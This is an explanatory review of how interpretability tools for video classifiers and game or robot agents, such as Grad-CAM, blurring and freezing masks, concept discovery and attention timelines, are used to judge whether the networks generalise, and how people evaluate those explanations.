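# Human interpretability as a test of whether video and image-sequence networks generalise

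## What does it mean to judge generalisation by looking at what a network uses?

A video network is a neural network that takes in a sequence of images and has learned its task from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down. Video networks label clips by the action in them, play computer games and control cars and robot arms. Nobody can tell why a network gave an output by reading the millions of numbers inside it, so researchers have built tools that show which parts of a video affected the output. If these tools show that a network relies on rackets to recognise tennis, most viewers will expect it to work on new footage, but they will expect mistakes if it relies on the colour of the court. They are inferring how the network will perform from what it uses, and that inference can go wrong at several points.

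The networks are either classifiers or agents. A classifier receives a finished clip and returns a label such as "playing tennis". Much of the research uses Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips of human actions. *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (Hiley, Preece and Hicks, 2019) reports that Kinetics started with 300,000 samples and became a standard benchmark. An agent receives a stream of frames and chooses an action as each one arrives. *Understanding RL Vision* describes an agent for CoinRun, a platform game in which a character has to get past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The network receives one 64 by 64 pixel frame at a time and picks one of nine moves. It has no memory, so the game shows the character's speed as two shaded squares in the corner of each frame. Other agents carry memory from frame to frame. Unlike a classifier's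 labels, any agent's actions affect its later input, as when a driving agent steers the wrong way and changes what the camera shows next.

"Dynamic images" here means images that change, which covers both sorts of input. *Action Recognition with Dynamic Image Networks* (Bilen, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) used the phrase differently, for a single still picture that summarises the appearance and movement of a whole clip, rather like a photograph with motion blur. This allowed a network built for photographs to process video.

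### Two kinds of new material

Generalisation means performing well on material from outside the training set, and it has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the new material is of the same kind as the training material. Researchers test for this by shuffling a dataset, training on most of it and keeping the rest back as a held-out test. In the stronger form, the new material differs systematically from the training material, which is known as a distribution shift. In CoinRun, for example, a new level from the generator that made the training levels would test the weaker form, while a level with the coin halfway along would test the stronger one.

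The two often differ because of a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, give the example of a person playing the violin on a baseball field. A classifier may label the clip "playing baseball" because the field and the sport appeared together in its training clips. In their tests with swapped backgrounds, video classifiers made this kind of error.

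A held-out test set from the same source as the training data can miss a shortcut entirely. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a toy experiment on still images. A network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. It could solve the task in at least three ways, by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The held-out pictures kept the same arrangement, so all three rules do well on them and the score cannot distinguish between them. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. Making the dataset bigger does not in itself solve the problem, since a larger sample from the same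 source usually contains the same coincidences.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, state the idea formally for agents. They divide the factors behind an observation *x* into relevant factors *u*, which determine the right action *y*, and irrelevant factors *v*, which do not. The position of an object and the wording of an instruction are relevant, while the camera angle is irrelevant. A network has learned a shortcut if its choice of action given the whole observation, π(*y*|*x*), differs from its choice given the relevant factors alone, π(*y*|*u*). It can learn one whenever *u* and *v* are not independent in the training data. In one demonstration, they further trained π0, a general-purpose robot network, on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and a different instruction filmed from viewpoint B. When they then gave it B's instruction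 from viewpoint A, the robot carried out A's instruction instead. Testing on held-out recordings with the usual pairings would not have exposed this.

An agent with a better held-out score can even perform worse when it acts. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a network that learns to drive by copying a human, from pictures that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" therefore fits the recordings very well, but it is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the network brakes. They also reproduce results from an earlier study of driving in the video game GTA V, which compared two networks of the same design. The one that also received the car's past path matched held-out recordings better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989,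 where lower is better). When put in control of the car, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4.

How far performance falls under a distribution shift depends on the network, and the best results for robots have improved quickly. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which tests simulated robot arms on tasks with alterations such as different cameras, lighting and objects, found that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that success nearly collapsed when objects merely started in different positions. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 77.3% success across the altered LIBERO-Plus tasks for a network trained only on the unaltered ones, but only 36.6% on those that changed the robot's starting state.

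### What a saliency map shows

Testing a network under changed conditions shows only how it handles the changes that were tried. Looking inside the network seems to offer a way to predict how it will handle others. In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) call accuracy on a held-out test necessary but insufficient. They list "robustness forecasting" among the uses of their maps, reasoning that a classifier that relies on how objects look should do worse when those objects are covered, and one that relies on movement should do worse when the viewpoint or frame rate changes.

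The usual tool is the saliency map, a heatmap that scores how much each part of an image or video affects the network's output, with the most influential parts shown brightest. One way to make it is to blur a small patch, rerun the network and measure how much the output changes, then repeat this for every other patch. Other methods use signals inside the network.

Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, made such maps for the Video Swin Transformer, a classifier trained on Kinetics-400, which has 400 action labels. They show two maps for the label "playing tennis". In one clip the bright areas are on the moving rackets, while in the other they cover the court but not the players.

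If the racket map is accurate, the pixels around the rackets mattered to the tennis score in that clip. The map doesn't show whether the movement mattered, since the shape of a motionless racket might have been enough. Hiley and colleagues point out that a heatmap over video makes it hard to see whether an area scores highly for its appearance or for its motion. Vasu and colleagues make the same point with a kitchen robot that labels a clip "put-down plate". A bright patch over the plate could mean that the network recognises the plate and guesses the action, or that it recognises the downward movement and guesses the object. The first kind of network will fail when a hand hides the plate, and the second will fail when someone lowers something else.

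The court map looks like evidence of a shortcut. If nearly all the tennis in the training clips took place on courts, the court was a good cue there, but it would be a bad one for children playing in the street or for a wedding party at a tennis club. However, the same network also produced the racket map, so perhaps it uses whichever cue is clearer and could still classify the street game correctly. The map may also misrepresent what the network uses. The map alone cannot show which of these explanations is right. Saha and colleagues present the court picture as a limitation of Grad-CAM, the method that drew the map, and cite earlier work in which networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, gave maps similar to those of trained networks. *SoccerLens* (Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues, 2026) mentions the same pattern, tennis recognised by the court instead of the player, as an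 example of a fault in the network.

### From a map to a forecast in four steps

A viewer who goes from the racket map to the forecast that this network will recognise tennis in new conditions has accepted four things:

1. **The map reports what the network used.** The racket pixels did move the score, and the map is not an artefact of the method that drew it.
2. **The viewer names that feature correctly.** The map contains only bright pixels. "The swing of the racket" is the viewer's description, and the network may have responded to the racket's outline or to the player's sleeve.
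3. **The feature still goes with the right answer in the new conditions.** A swinging racket is a good sign of tennis until the new footage includes badminton.
4. **The network uses the feature properly there.** It still has to pick out the racket at dusk or from an overhead camera, and to give it enough weight against everything else in the frame.

Whether a feature still goes with the right answer depends on the world as well as the network. Geirhos and colleagues write that a network generalises under a distribution shift only if the features it selected are still present afterwards. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, which is why the fourth step is needed. For new examples of the same kind, the third step holds almost automatically because the coincidences of the training data persist, so the court is about as good a cue as the racket. A viewer's sense of what is reasonable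 is most useful when the conditions change, which is also when it is hardest to check.

Forecasts of failure involve the same steps. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) studied an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong, the table-tennis video game, more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the saliency map marked the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They reasoned that the ball and opponent move in a fully predictable way, so the agent could win with a precise series of actions. They took the map as evidence that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent and was not robust. The argument is good, but it relies on the map and their knowledge of the game, and a match against a different opponent would test it directly. Elsharkawi and colleagues reason similarly about football. They had annotators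 mark the players and objects relevant to each event, and found that the maps of accurate football-video models never scored above 50% for agreement with those marks, even on the loosest definition of relevance. They concluded that the models had learned shortcuts, but low agreement could also mean that the maps don't accurately show what the models use.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing people find it, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the network reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is usually cited for this distinction, though it is about language systems and draws on earlier definitions. The two properties are easy to confuse, but an explanation can have either without the other. The racket map is plausible whether or not the network used the rackets, and the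 court map may be faithful even though it looks odd.

Faithfulness concerns only the first step, whether the map shows what the network used. A viewer can still give the wrong name to the bright region in a faithful map, and the map doesn't guarantee that the feature will work for badminton or at dusk. Plausibility is the viewer's judgement that the feature, once named, makes sense. People then treat that judgement as a prediction that the feature will work elsewhere, which is the third step. Sometimes they also treat it as proof of the first step, the mistake that worries Jacovi and Goldberg. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *EvalAttAI* (2023) similarly warns that a heatmap on a still image can look right because its important pixels are inside the object, but can still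 misrepresent the features the network used.

Grading maps by eye can also penalise accurate methods. If a network relies on the court, its map should highlight the court, but a researcher who prefers sensible-looking maps will give a lower rating to the method that correctly shows this. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, reports the criticism that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the network's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests whose results vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem.

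Plausible maps might still predict performance even if they are not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights don't show how the classifier decided, but users will make better decisions if they trust only the answers with highlighted content words. Video networks that generalise might likewise tend to produce sensible-looking maps. This link would not depend on the four steps, and establishing it would require comparing many networks' maps with their results on new material.

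## How are the important regions and moments of a video computed?

Grad-CAM, which produced the two tennis maps, uses signals inside the network. Other methods change the video and measure how the output changes. Both kinds of method can put a bright patch over a racket, but what a viewer may conclude from the patch depends on how it was calculated.

### Grad-CAM over a sequence of frames

A convolutional network slides small filters over its input, layer after layer. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of numbers, its activations, which are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM builds its map by adding these grids together, each multiplied by a weight. The weight is large if a small rise in the filter's activations would greatly raise the score for the chosen label.

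Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, adapted this to video by calculating the weights separately for each time step. If F is the score for the label, and a(k, i, j, t) is the activation of filter k at row i, column j and time t, then

w(k, t) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂a(k, i, j, t)

map(i, j, t) = Σₖ w(k, t) · a(k, i, j, t)

The first line averages, over the whole grid, the rate at which F changes with the filter's activations (Z is a normalising constant). The second adds up the weighted grids. Negative values are set to zero because those areas probably count towards other labels. The result is then enlarged to the size of the frame.

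The map appears as soft patches that drift across the clip. Much of the softness comes from enlarging a coarse grid to the size of the video. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, applied Grad-CAM to a classifier that took 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels. Its last layer held a 7 by 7 grid with one time step for every eight frames, so the map had only two time steps for the whole clip, and interpolation filled in the rest. A racket swing could begin and end within one time step. To get finer timing, Mänttäri and colleagues altered their network to keep one time step for every two frames.

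The map does not show what pattern the filters respond to. Its timing is also uncertain, because in many video networks each activation in the last layer combines several neighbouring frames. A patch may therefore be bright at one moment because of something that happened slightly earlier or later.

### Blurring patches of an agent's view

Greydanus and colleagues took the other route for their Atari agents, blurring one small patch of the current frame at a time. The altered frame is a mixture of the original and a blurred copy:

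altered frame = original × (1 − G) + blurred copy × G

Here G is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades smoothly to 0 within a few pixels. They preferred a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and a colour the network might respond to. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain.

The saliency of the point (i, j) at time t is half the squared change in the policy's outputs:

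S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π(I₁, …, Iₜ) − π(I₁, …, I′ₜ)‖²

I₁ to Iₜ are the frames so far, I′ₜ is the altered current frame, and π is the list of scores the network gives the available actions before it turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose three actions score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 before the blur and 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5 after it. The changes are 1.0, 0.5 and 0, their squares add up to 1.25, and the saliency is half of that, 0.625. Greydanus and colleagues calculated this for one point in every 5 by 5 patch, or 256 runs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. They made a second map in the same way for the agent's estimate of its future reward.

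Such maps can show a change of strategy when played as a video. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a strong agent digs a tunnel through one side of the wall. The reward map was nearly blank at first, but 20 frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames.

Because the formula squares the change, the map does not show whether a patch pushes the agent to move up or down. A more serious problem is that the blur affects only the current frame, so the agent keeps whatever it retained from earlier frames. In the Pong map where the ball stayed dark, the current image of the ball added little to what the agent already had. Greydanus and colleagues took the darkness as a sign of overfitting to one opponent, but an agent that tracked the ball from memory could produce the same map.

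They tried to measure the effect of memory separately by shrinking the numbers in the agent's memory by 1% and recording how far its outputs moved. In Pong and Breakout, the outputs moved most just before the ball met the paddle. They called this result preliminary because any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

### Why one heatmap mixes appearance and movement

Blurring one patch at a time can miss regions that matter only in combination. Li and colleagues instead use an algorithm to search for the best mask over every pixel of every frame. The mask keeps a fixed share of the pixels sharp and blurs the rest, and the best mask is the one that gives the label the highest score. The search also favours sharp pixels grouped in small ellipsoids that span neighbouring frames, so that the result looks like a tube following an object. Classifiers could still give the right label a high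 probability when only 5% of the pixels stayed sharp. In some basketball footage, those pixels showed the backboard and not the player.

This mask, the agent maps and Grad-CAM all give one number for each place and moment, so none of them can show whether the "put-down plate" robot relies on the plate's outline or its descent. Blurring the plate throughout the clip obscures both, so a network that relies on either one loses confidence, and its map highlights the plate. A sharper map would not tell these networks apart. Doing so requires stopping the plate's movement while keeping the plate in view.

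### Freezing and reversing frames

Mänttäri and colleagues devised two such changes while comparing how two kinds of network handle time. Their temporal mask gives each frame a number m(t) between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the frame is to be altered. The "freeze" operation replaces a marked frame with the one before it:

new frame(t) = (1 − m(t)) × original frame(t) + m(t) × new frame(t − 1)

The "reverse" operation finds each unbroken run of frames with mask values above 0.1 and plays that run backwards. With six frames and a mask on the third and fourth, the network receives these sequences:

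| Position in the clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frame shown under freeze | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Frame shown under reverse | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Under freeze, position 3 receives a copy of frame 2. Position 4 copies whatever now stands at position 3, which is frame 2 again.

Nobody chooses the mask by hand. An algorithm starts with a mask in the middle of the clip and improves it through 300 small steps, each of which lowers a loss, a number that measures how bad the mask is:

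L = λ₁ Σ m(t) + λ₂ Σ |m(t + 1) − m(t)|^β + F

F is the network's score for the label after the change, so the search favours frames whose alteration lowers that score. The first term penalises every marked frame, and the second penalises every jump between marked and unmarked frames, which discourages scattered masks. For Something-Something V2, a dataset of 174 everyday actions with arbitrary objects, λ₁ was 0.01, λ₂ was 0.02 and β was 3. The mask in the table has two marked frames and two jumps, so its penalty is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. Marking frames 2 and 5 instead would make four jumps and raise the penalty to 0.10. The mask in the table is better than no mask only if it lowers the score by more than 0.06.

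The viewer sees a strip of frames with the critical ones marked, and the scores before and after those frames are altered. In a clip of two objects passing each other, the mask covered only the frames where they first passed. The network's score for its label fell from 0.999 to 0.002 when those frames were frozen and to 0.414 when they were reversed. For a clip of hand-clapping from another dataset, freezing lowered the score from 0.999 to 0.026, but reversing left it at 0.999, since a clap looks much the same in either direction. This suggests that this network needed the movement of the hands but not its direction.

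However, freezing removes pictures as well as movement. In the six-frame example, the pictures in frames 3 and 4 are lost, so the score may fall because an object visible only in those frames is missing. Reversal keeps every picture, so a fall under reversal is better evidence that order matters, although reversal also creates jumps (from frame 2 to 4, and from 3 to 5) that ordinary footage doesn't have. The mask also doesn't show where in the frame to look. Mänttäri and colleagues showed it beside Grad-CAM maps, so the viewer has to connect the two.

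### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers can use deletion and insertion scores to judge which method's map better reflects what the network used, without asking people whether the map looks sensible. For deletion, a program removes pixels in stages, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, until none are left. It records the label's score at each stage and takes the area under the curve, which can be approximated by averaging the scores. If the label scores 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 after each successive quarter of the pixels is removed, the average is about 0.13. A map that ranked the pixels badly might give 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, an average of about 0.43. A lower deletion score is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred clip and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better.

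The two scores can rank the same methods differently. Li and colleagues found that random maps beat Grad-CAM on deletion. A person could still recognise a clip with scattered holes, but the network's score collapsed, presumably because the input was unlike anything in the training material. They therefore stopped using deletion and relied on insertion. Vasu and colleagues prefer deletion, because insertion favours large masks. When they enlarged artificial masks from 5% to 60% of the clip, keeping the share of well-chosen positions the same, insertion scores rose by 16% to 61%, while deletion scores changed by only 9% to 12%.

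Both objections are sound, but they may not apply equally to every experiment. Li and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with the average of the training data. Vasu and colleagues use blur and copies of nearby frames, which stay closer to real footage and so may cause fewer false collapses. Even so, with one setting in their tuning runs, the mask over frames shrank to almost nothing and the deletion score was nearly perfect, but the frames it kept could not support the prediction. They conclude that a low deletion score alone does not establish a good explanation.

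### Separate masks for where and when

Vasu and colleagues (November 2026) combine blurring and freezing in one search with two masks. The "where" mask A has a value for every pixel of every frame, and the "when" mask M has one value per frame. A value of 1 means "keep", the opposite of the convention in Mänttäri and colleagues. The method blurs pixels outside A and replaces each frame outside M with a copy of the nearest kept frame. If M keeps only frames 2 and 5 of a six-frame clip, the network receives frames 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5.

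The search needs a reason to put different evidence into each mask. Some kitchen classifiers supply one, because they give separate answers for the noun ("plate") and the verb ("put down"). The noun's probability is meant to guide A and the verb's to guide M. The loss is

L = −log p(noun) − log p(verb) + λ₁ area(A) + λ₂ area(M) + λ₃ smoothness(A) + λ₄ separation(A, M)

- **Prediction.** The two logarithms grow when the altered clip makes the network less confident of its original noun and verb.
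- **Area.** These terms penalise a mask that exceeds a set size. A smaller mask costs nothing. The area term of Li and colleagues also penalised masks for being too small, which pushed them to fill the whole allowance.
- **Smoothness.** This is the term of Li and colleagues that favours connected tubes.
- **Separation.** This is the average of A × (1 − M), which charges for highlighted pixels in frames that the when mask has discarded. The network never receives those pixels, so highlighting them would be meaningless.

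For "put-down plate", a network that recognises the plate and guesses the action should stay confident with almost no distinct frames, so M should shrink. If the network relies on the lowering movement, M should keep frames from the descent. In a real clip labelled "pour water", M kept two frames out of eight, both showing the hand working the tap above a pot, and A covered the tap, the pot and the hand. For "wash", M kept an average of only 0.8 frames out of eight while the network stayed about 90% confident of the verb, which suggests that a sink and running water were enough. That average comes from only five clips, and Vasu and colleagues present the shortcut as a hypothesis to test by freezing the whole clip on one frame.

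The masks were compared with five alternatives on three datasets. EPIC-Kitchens-55 and EGTEA Gaze+ contain kitchen footage from cameras worn by the cooks. The labels in Something-Something V2, such as "pushing something from left to right", do not divide into a noun and a verb, so the method uses a single label score for that dataset. An extra term, 1 − cos(M, flow), pulls the "when" mask towards frames with many moving pixels. The results below are for TSM, a convolutional video classifier, with the best alternative's results in brackets.

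| | EPIC-Kitchens-55 | EGTEA Gaze+ | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 9,385 | 400 | 200 |
| Deletion score, where (lower is better) | 0.10 (0.15) | 0.27 (0.41) | 0.11 (0.08) |
| Deletion score, when (lower is better) | 0.21 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.77) | 0.11 (0.39) |
| Insertion score, where (higher is better) | 0.44 (0.59) | 0.75 (0.81) | 0.31 (0.39) |
| Pixels kept | 10.3% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
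| Frames kept | 24.5% | 37.9% | 22.1% |
| Clips whose label survives on the kept frames | 98% | 99% | 13% |

The two-mask method has the best deletion score in five of the six comparisons, and in all six with a second classifier, TimeSformer. It scores less well on insertion, which is expected if insertion favours large masks, since its own are small. The kitchen results are strong, with a quarter to two fifths of the frames nearly always preserving the label. On Something-Something V2, where labels depend most on movement, the kept frames preserve the label in only 13% of clips. Removing them does damage the prediction, so they are part of the evidence for it, but not all of it.

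Vasu and colleagues also measured how well the masks separate the noun from the verb. On 200 EGTEA clips, they calculated how strongly the noun and verb terms influenced each mask at the end of the search. With complete separation, only the noun would influence the where mask and only the verb would influence the when mask. In the median clip, the verb's influence on the where mask was 0.85 times the noun's, and the noun's influence on the when mask was 1.23 times the verb's. The when mask may therefore keep a frame because it shows the plate clearly rather than because the lowering happens there. Separate noun and verb terms still help. Without them, in a test on 50 clips, the deletion scores rose from 0.13 to 0.15 for where and from 0.23 to 0.29 for when. The names "where" and "when" correctly describe what each mask changes, but they should not be read as "appearance" and "movement".

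The extra term for Something-Something V2 has a similar effect. The correlation between the when mask and the amount of movement in each frame is 0.37 with the term and −0.21 without it. The mask shown to viewers therefore partly reflects the researchers' assumption that moving frames matter.

### Concepts that run through space and time

A mask marks pixels in one clip, and the viewer has to name what they show. Concept discovery looks for patterns that recur inside the network across many clips, so people have more examples to use when naming them. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for video transformers, which cut a clip into small blocks and let each block draw information from the others. This exchange happens in parallel components called heads, each of which combines the blocks in its own way.

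The procedure starts with 30 clips. For every head, an algorithm groups neighbouring blocks with similar internal activity into tubes that extend through space and time. It then averages the activity inside each tube to get a single list of numbers. These lists are stacked into a table T, and a second algorithm looks for non-negative tables G and C that make ‖T − TGC‖² as small as possible. This describes every tube as a mixture of a few typical patterns, called concepts, which are each built from the tubes.

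Kowal and colleagues rank concepts by removing them and measuring how much accuracy falls. Removing one at a time barely affects a transformer, because other heads carry much of the same information. They therefore remove a large random set at once and repeat this 4,000 times or more. A concept's importance is the total fall in accuracy over the rounds that removed it, divided by the number of all rounds. To test the ranking on six labels that involve spilling, they deleted the lowest-ranked third of the heads, and accuracy on those labels rose from 37.1% to 41.4%.

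A viewer sees the same concept as a coloured tube in several clips. For "dropping something into something", the most important concept in one network covered the object until its release, and then the object and its container. The second most important concept covered only the container, in a ring around the object. Both are easy to name, and a viewer can easily see why they would help to tell "into" from "behind". The third concept was a fixed region of the frame that did not follow anything. Three of the four networks had concepts that tracked hands. The fourth, which had trained only on synthetic video, did not.

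Kowal and colleagues checked some of the concepts in a network that tracks hidden objects against the true outlines. The concept that best matched containers overlapped with them by 73.8%, close to the 78.2% for the network's own output. For the tracked object, the overlap was 19.2% for the best concept and 36.8% for the output. These are the best matches among many concepts, so a typical concept may fit its name less well.

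The method also favours concepts that people can name. Kowal and colleagues chose an algorithm that makes connected tubes partly because people can interpret them more easily, and they acknowledge that it has trouble with concepts that are not confined to one area. If a network relied on overall lighting or camera shake, the tubes might break up that pattern or miss it. A set of sensible concepts is therefore weaker evidence of sensible processing than it appears.

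### Models that answer questions about video

A video-language model receives a clip with a written question and writes an answer, so its evidence may lie in the words as well as the frames. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, divided the credit between them with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a reward among players. Imagine that everything starts hidden and the frames and words appear one by one in some order. The credit for frame i is the rise in the right answer's score when that frame appears, averaged over all n! possible orders:

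φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ over orders [r(everything before i, and i) − r(everything before i)]

Here r is the score for the right answer. There are far too many orders to try them all, so the values were estimated from 5,000 combinations per question.

In the six models studied, single frames mostly received much less credit than single words, especially in models that take many frames. Frames can receive little credit even when a model uses the video. If 180 frames all show the same hat and any one of them is enough, each receives only 1/180 of the credit. Hiding the whole video tests more directly whether a model uses it. VideoLLaMA3 answered 70% of 50 questions about first-person footage correctly, and 44% with every frame blacked out, where guessing would give 20%. It used the video, but it could answer many of the questions from the text alone. Nearly identical frames also sometimes received very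 different scores, so it is risky to base an explanation on any one frame.

Rerunning a network thousands of times per question takes a lot of computation, and some methods from 2026 need only the run that produces the answer. One of them, *READ* (2026), is for video classifiers that pass a running summary from one moment to the next. It traces the contents of the summary back to parts of the clip. In its example, "open a champagne bottle", the highlighting stays on the bottle throughout. As with the racket, the map doesn't show whether the act of opening mattered or only the bottle.

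*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to find which seconds of a video influenced a video-language model's answer. Attention is the set of weights with which the model draws on each part of its input as it writes a word. One second of video covers hundreds of input positions, each with a tiny weight, so picking the single highest weight finds the relevant seconds no better than chance. *OmniTrace* instead adds up all the weights within each second, over all the words of a sentence and the last third of the model's layers. The viewer gets a timeline for each sentence of the answer, with the influential seconds marked.

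The timelines were tested by replacing the marked seconds with black frames and measuring how much less probable the model's original answer became. For whole answers from one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the marked seconds had 96% of the effect of those found by hiding each second in turn, a method that took 41 extra runs per question. For single sentences, the figure was about 60%. The effects were small in absolute terms because neighbouring seconds show much the same thing. The timeline also doesn't show where in the frame to look, so it can direct a viewer to the right part of a tennis match but can't distinguish the racket from the court.

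When asked to cite its own evidence, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave a valid time span in only 31% of its answers about video. The request also lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 55.3%.

Yan and colleagues also compared the rankings with the seconds that people marked as relevant. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the attention timeline scored 0.64. Hiding each second in turn scored 0.55, even though it directly measures the effect on the model and was more faithful for single sentences.

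## How do researchers decide whether a highlighted feature is meaningful to people?

Yan and colleagues could measure how well their rankings agreed with people's because annotators had already marked the relevant seconds. Most researchers judge explanations less formally. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a systematic review, covers 78 studies of networks that identify standard views in pregnancy scans. Of these, 63 used some form of explanation, but only nine compared the explanations with where sonographers looked or with labelled anatomy, and four reported evidence that explanations helped clinicians make better decisions or judge when to trust the network.

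The procedures run from loosest to strictest as follows:

| Procedure | Who judges | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Describing chosen clips | Usually the researchers themselves | The bright regions make sense to them |
| Blind rating | Recruited viewers or experts | High scores on stated criteria |
| Overlap with labels | A formula, applied to outlines of objects or body parts | The bright regions fall inside the outlines |
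| Comparison with human attention | A formula, applied to eye-tracking data | The map resembles where people looked |
| Prediction | Viewers, whose answers can be checked | Viewers predict the network's output better with the explanation than without it |

### Describing chosen clips

The two tennis maps are typical of the loosest procedure. Saha and colleagues picked the clips, looked at the maps and wrote that one of them "correctly highlights" the moving rackets, which assumes the network used the rackets. They also explain that such studies show so few examples because researchers can look through image heatmaps in batches but have to watch video heatmaps one at a time, which is impractical for a large collection.

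The few clips shown in papers are often ones that make the network look good. *Multiview deep learning improves detection of major cardiac conditions from echocardiography* presents heatmaps for heart ultrasound videos selected because the image quality was high and the network was more than 95% confident of disease. These maps reveal little about what the network does with a blurred or borderline scan.

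Cohen, Fiman and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning analysis of sinus-rhythm echocardiography for the identification of patients*, asked cardiologists to check whether the bright regions in their network's maps matched recognisable structures. The network analyses heart ultrasound videos, recorded while the heartbeat is normal, for signs that the patient has a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The test set had 17,121 patients, but the cardiologists reviewed maps only for selected examinations, mostly confident positives. The bright regions matched the valves, the left atrium and the wall between the atria, which are all structures that atrial fibrillation is known to affect.

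Cohen and colleagues describe this review as purely descriptive, but they also use it to argue that the network probably did not rely on the strip showing the heart's electrical trace, which they had left in the videos. They consider this shortcut unlikely partly because the maps mainly highlighted the heart, but acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. A few selected maps are weak evidence, since the strip may have mattered in examinations whose maps nobody looked at.

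Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, even by accident, and that researchers can see what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test. They add that many saliency methods emphasise edges, which catch people's eyes and so make a map look sensible. Vasu and colleagues warn against using confident-looking maps to defend wrong predictions.

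Fixing the examples in advance makes it a little harder to pick flattering ones. *READ* used the same clips to compare methods while the researchers adjusted their own method, so they could not swap in better-looking ones. But it also presents two violin clips separately, and the network classified both correctly.

### Rating without knowing the source

Ratings are more informative when raters don't know which method or network they are judging, and when they also rate something that should score badly. In *TraCE*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) used the second of these checks on a method that explains video classifiers through typical movements. The method follows points from frame to frame and groups similar paths into concepts, such as a movement to the left. Viewers saw a concept beside the four clips that activated it most strongly, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the movement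 in them. As a control, they also rated the same clips beside a randomly chosen concept of the same type. Each average below comes from 300 responses.

| Type of concept | Matching concept | Random concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement paths | 4.22 | 2.67 | 1.55 |
| Sequences of body poses | 2.52 | 2.55 | −0.03 |
| Written descriptions | 2.27 | 1.86 | 0.41 |

Pose sequences come last once the control is included, because viewers rated random poses just as highly as the right ones. Without the control, they would have come second. Lee and colleagues suggest that the poses looked alike because many of the clips showed simple actions by one person, such as sitting down. The control also shows that a score of 2.67 can mean no real match. Even a score of 4.22 means only that people recognised the movement in the clips, not that the network relied on it.

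In a second study, 50 people recruited online compared pairs of explanations for answers to questions about video, without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred movement paths to written descriptions in 70.4% of comparisons, and preferred them to pose sequences in 85.6%. Both networks had given the same correct answer in every pair, so viewers could not favour an explanation because its answer was right. However, they never judged an explanation of a mistake, which is where a shortcut would cause harm. Researchers have also used ratings of features to study CoinRun agents.

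Experts know what a sensible feature looks like in their field, but formal expert ratings of video explanations appear to be rare. Studies of still images and scans show some of the difficulties. In *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-based model*, a single expert rated heatmaps of ultrasound images of pelvic masses from 0 (complete disagreement) to 3 (complete agreement). The same expert's reading of the images served as the correct answer. Such a judge can report whether the network highlighted what they would have highlighted, but may also find reasons to approve a heatmap because they know the diagnosis is right.

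The result also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three pathologists gave heatmaps an average of 4.3 out of 5 for focusing on relevant parts of the cell, but 3.6 for providing enough information for a diagnosis. Each pathologist rated a different set of 50 images, so the ratings don't show whether they would have agreed.

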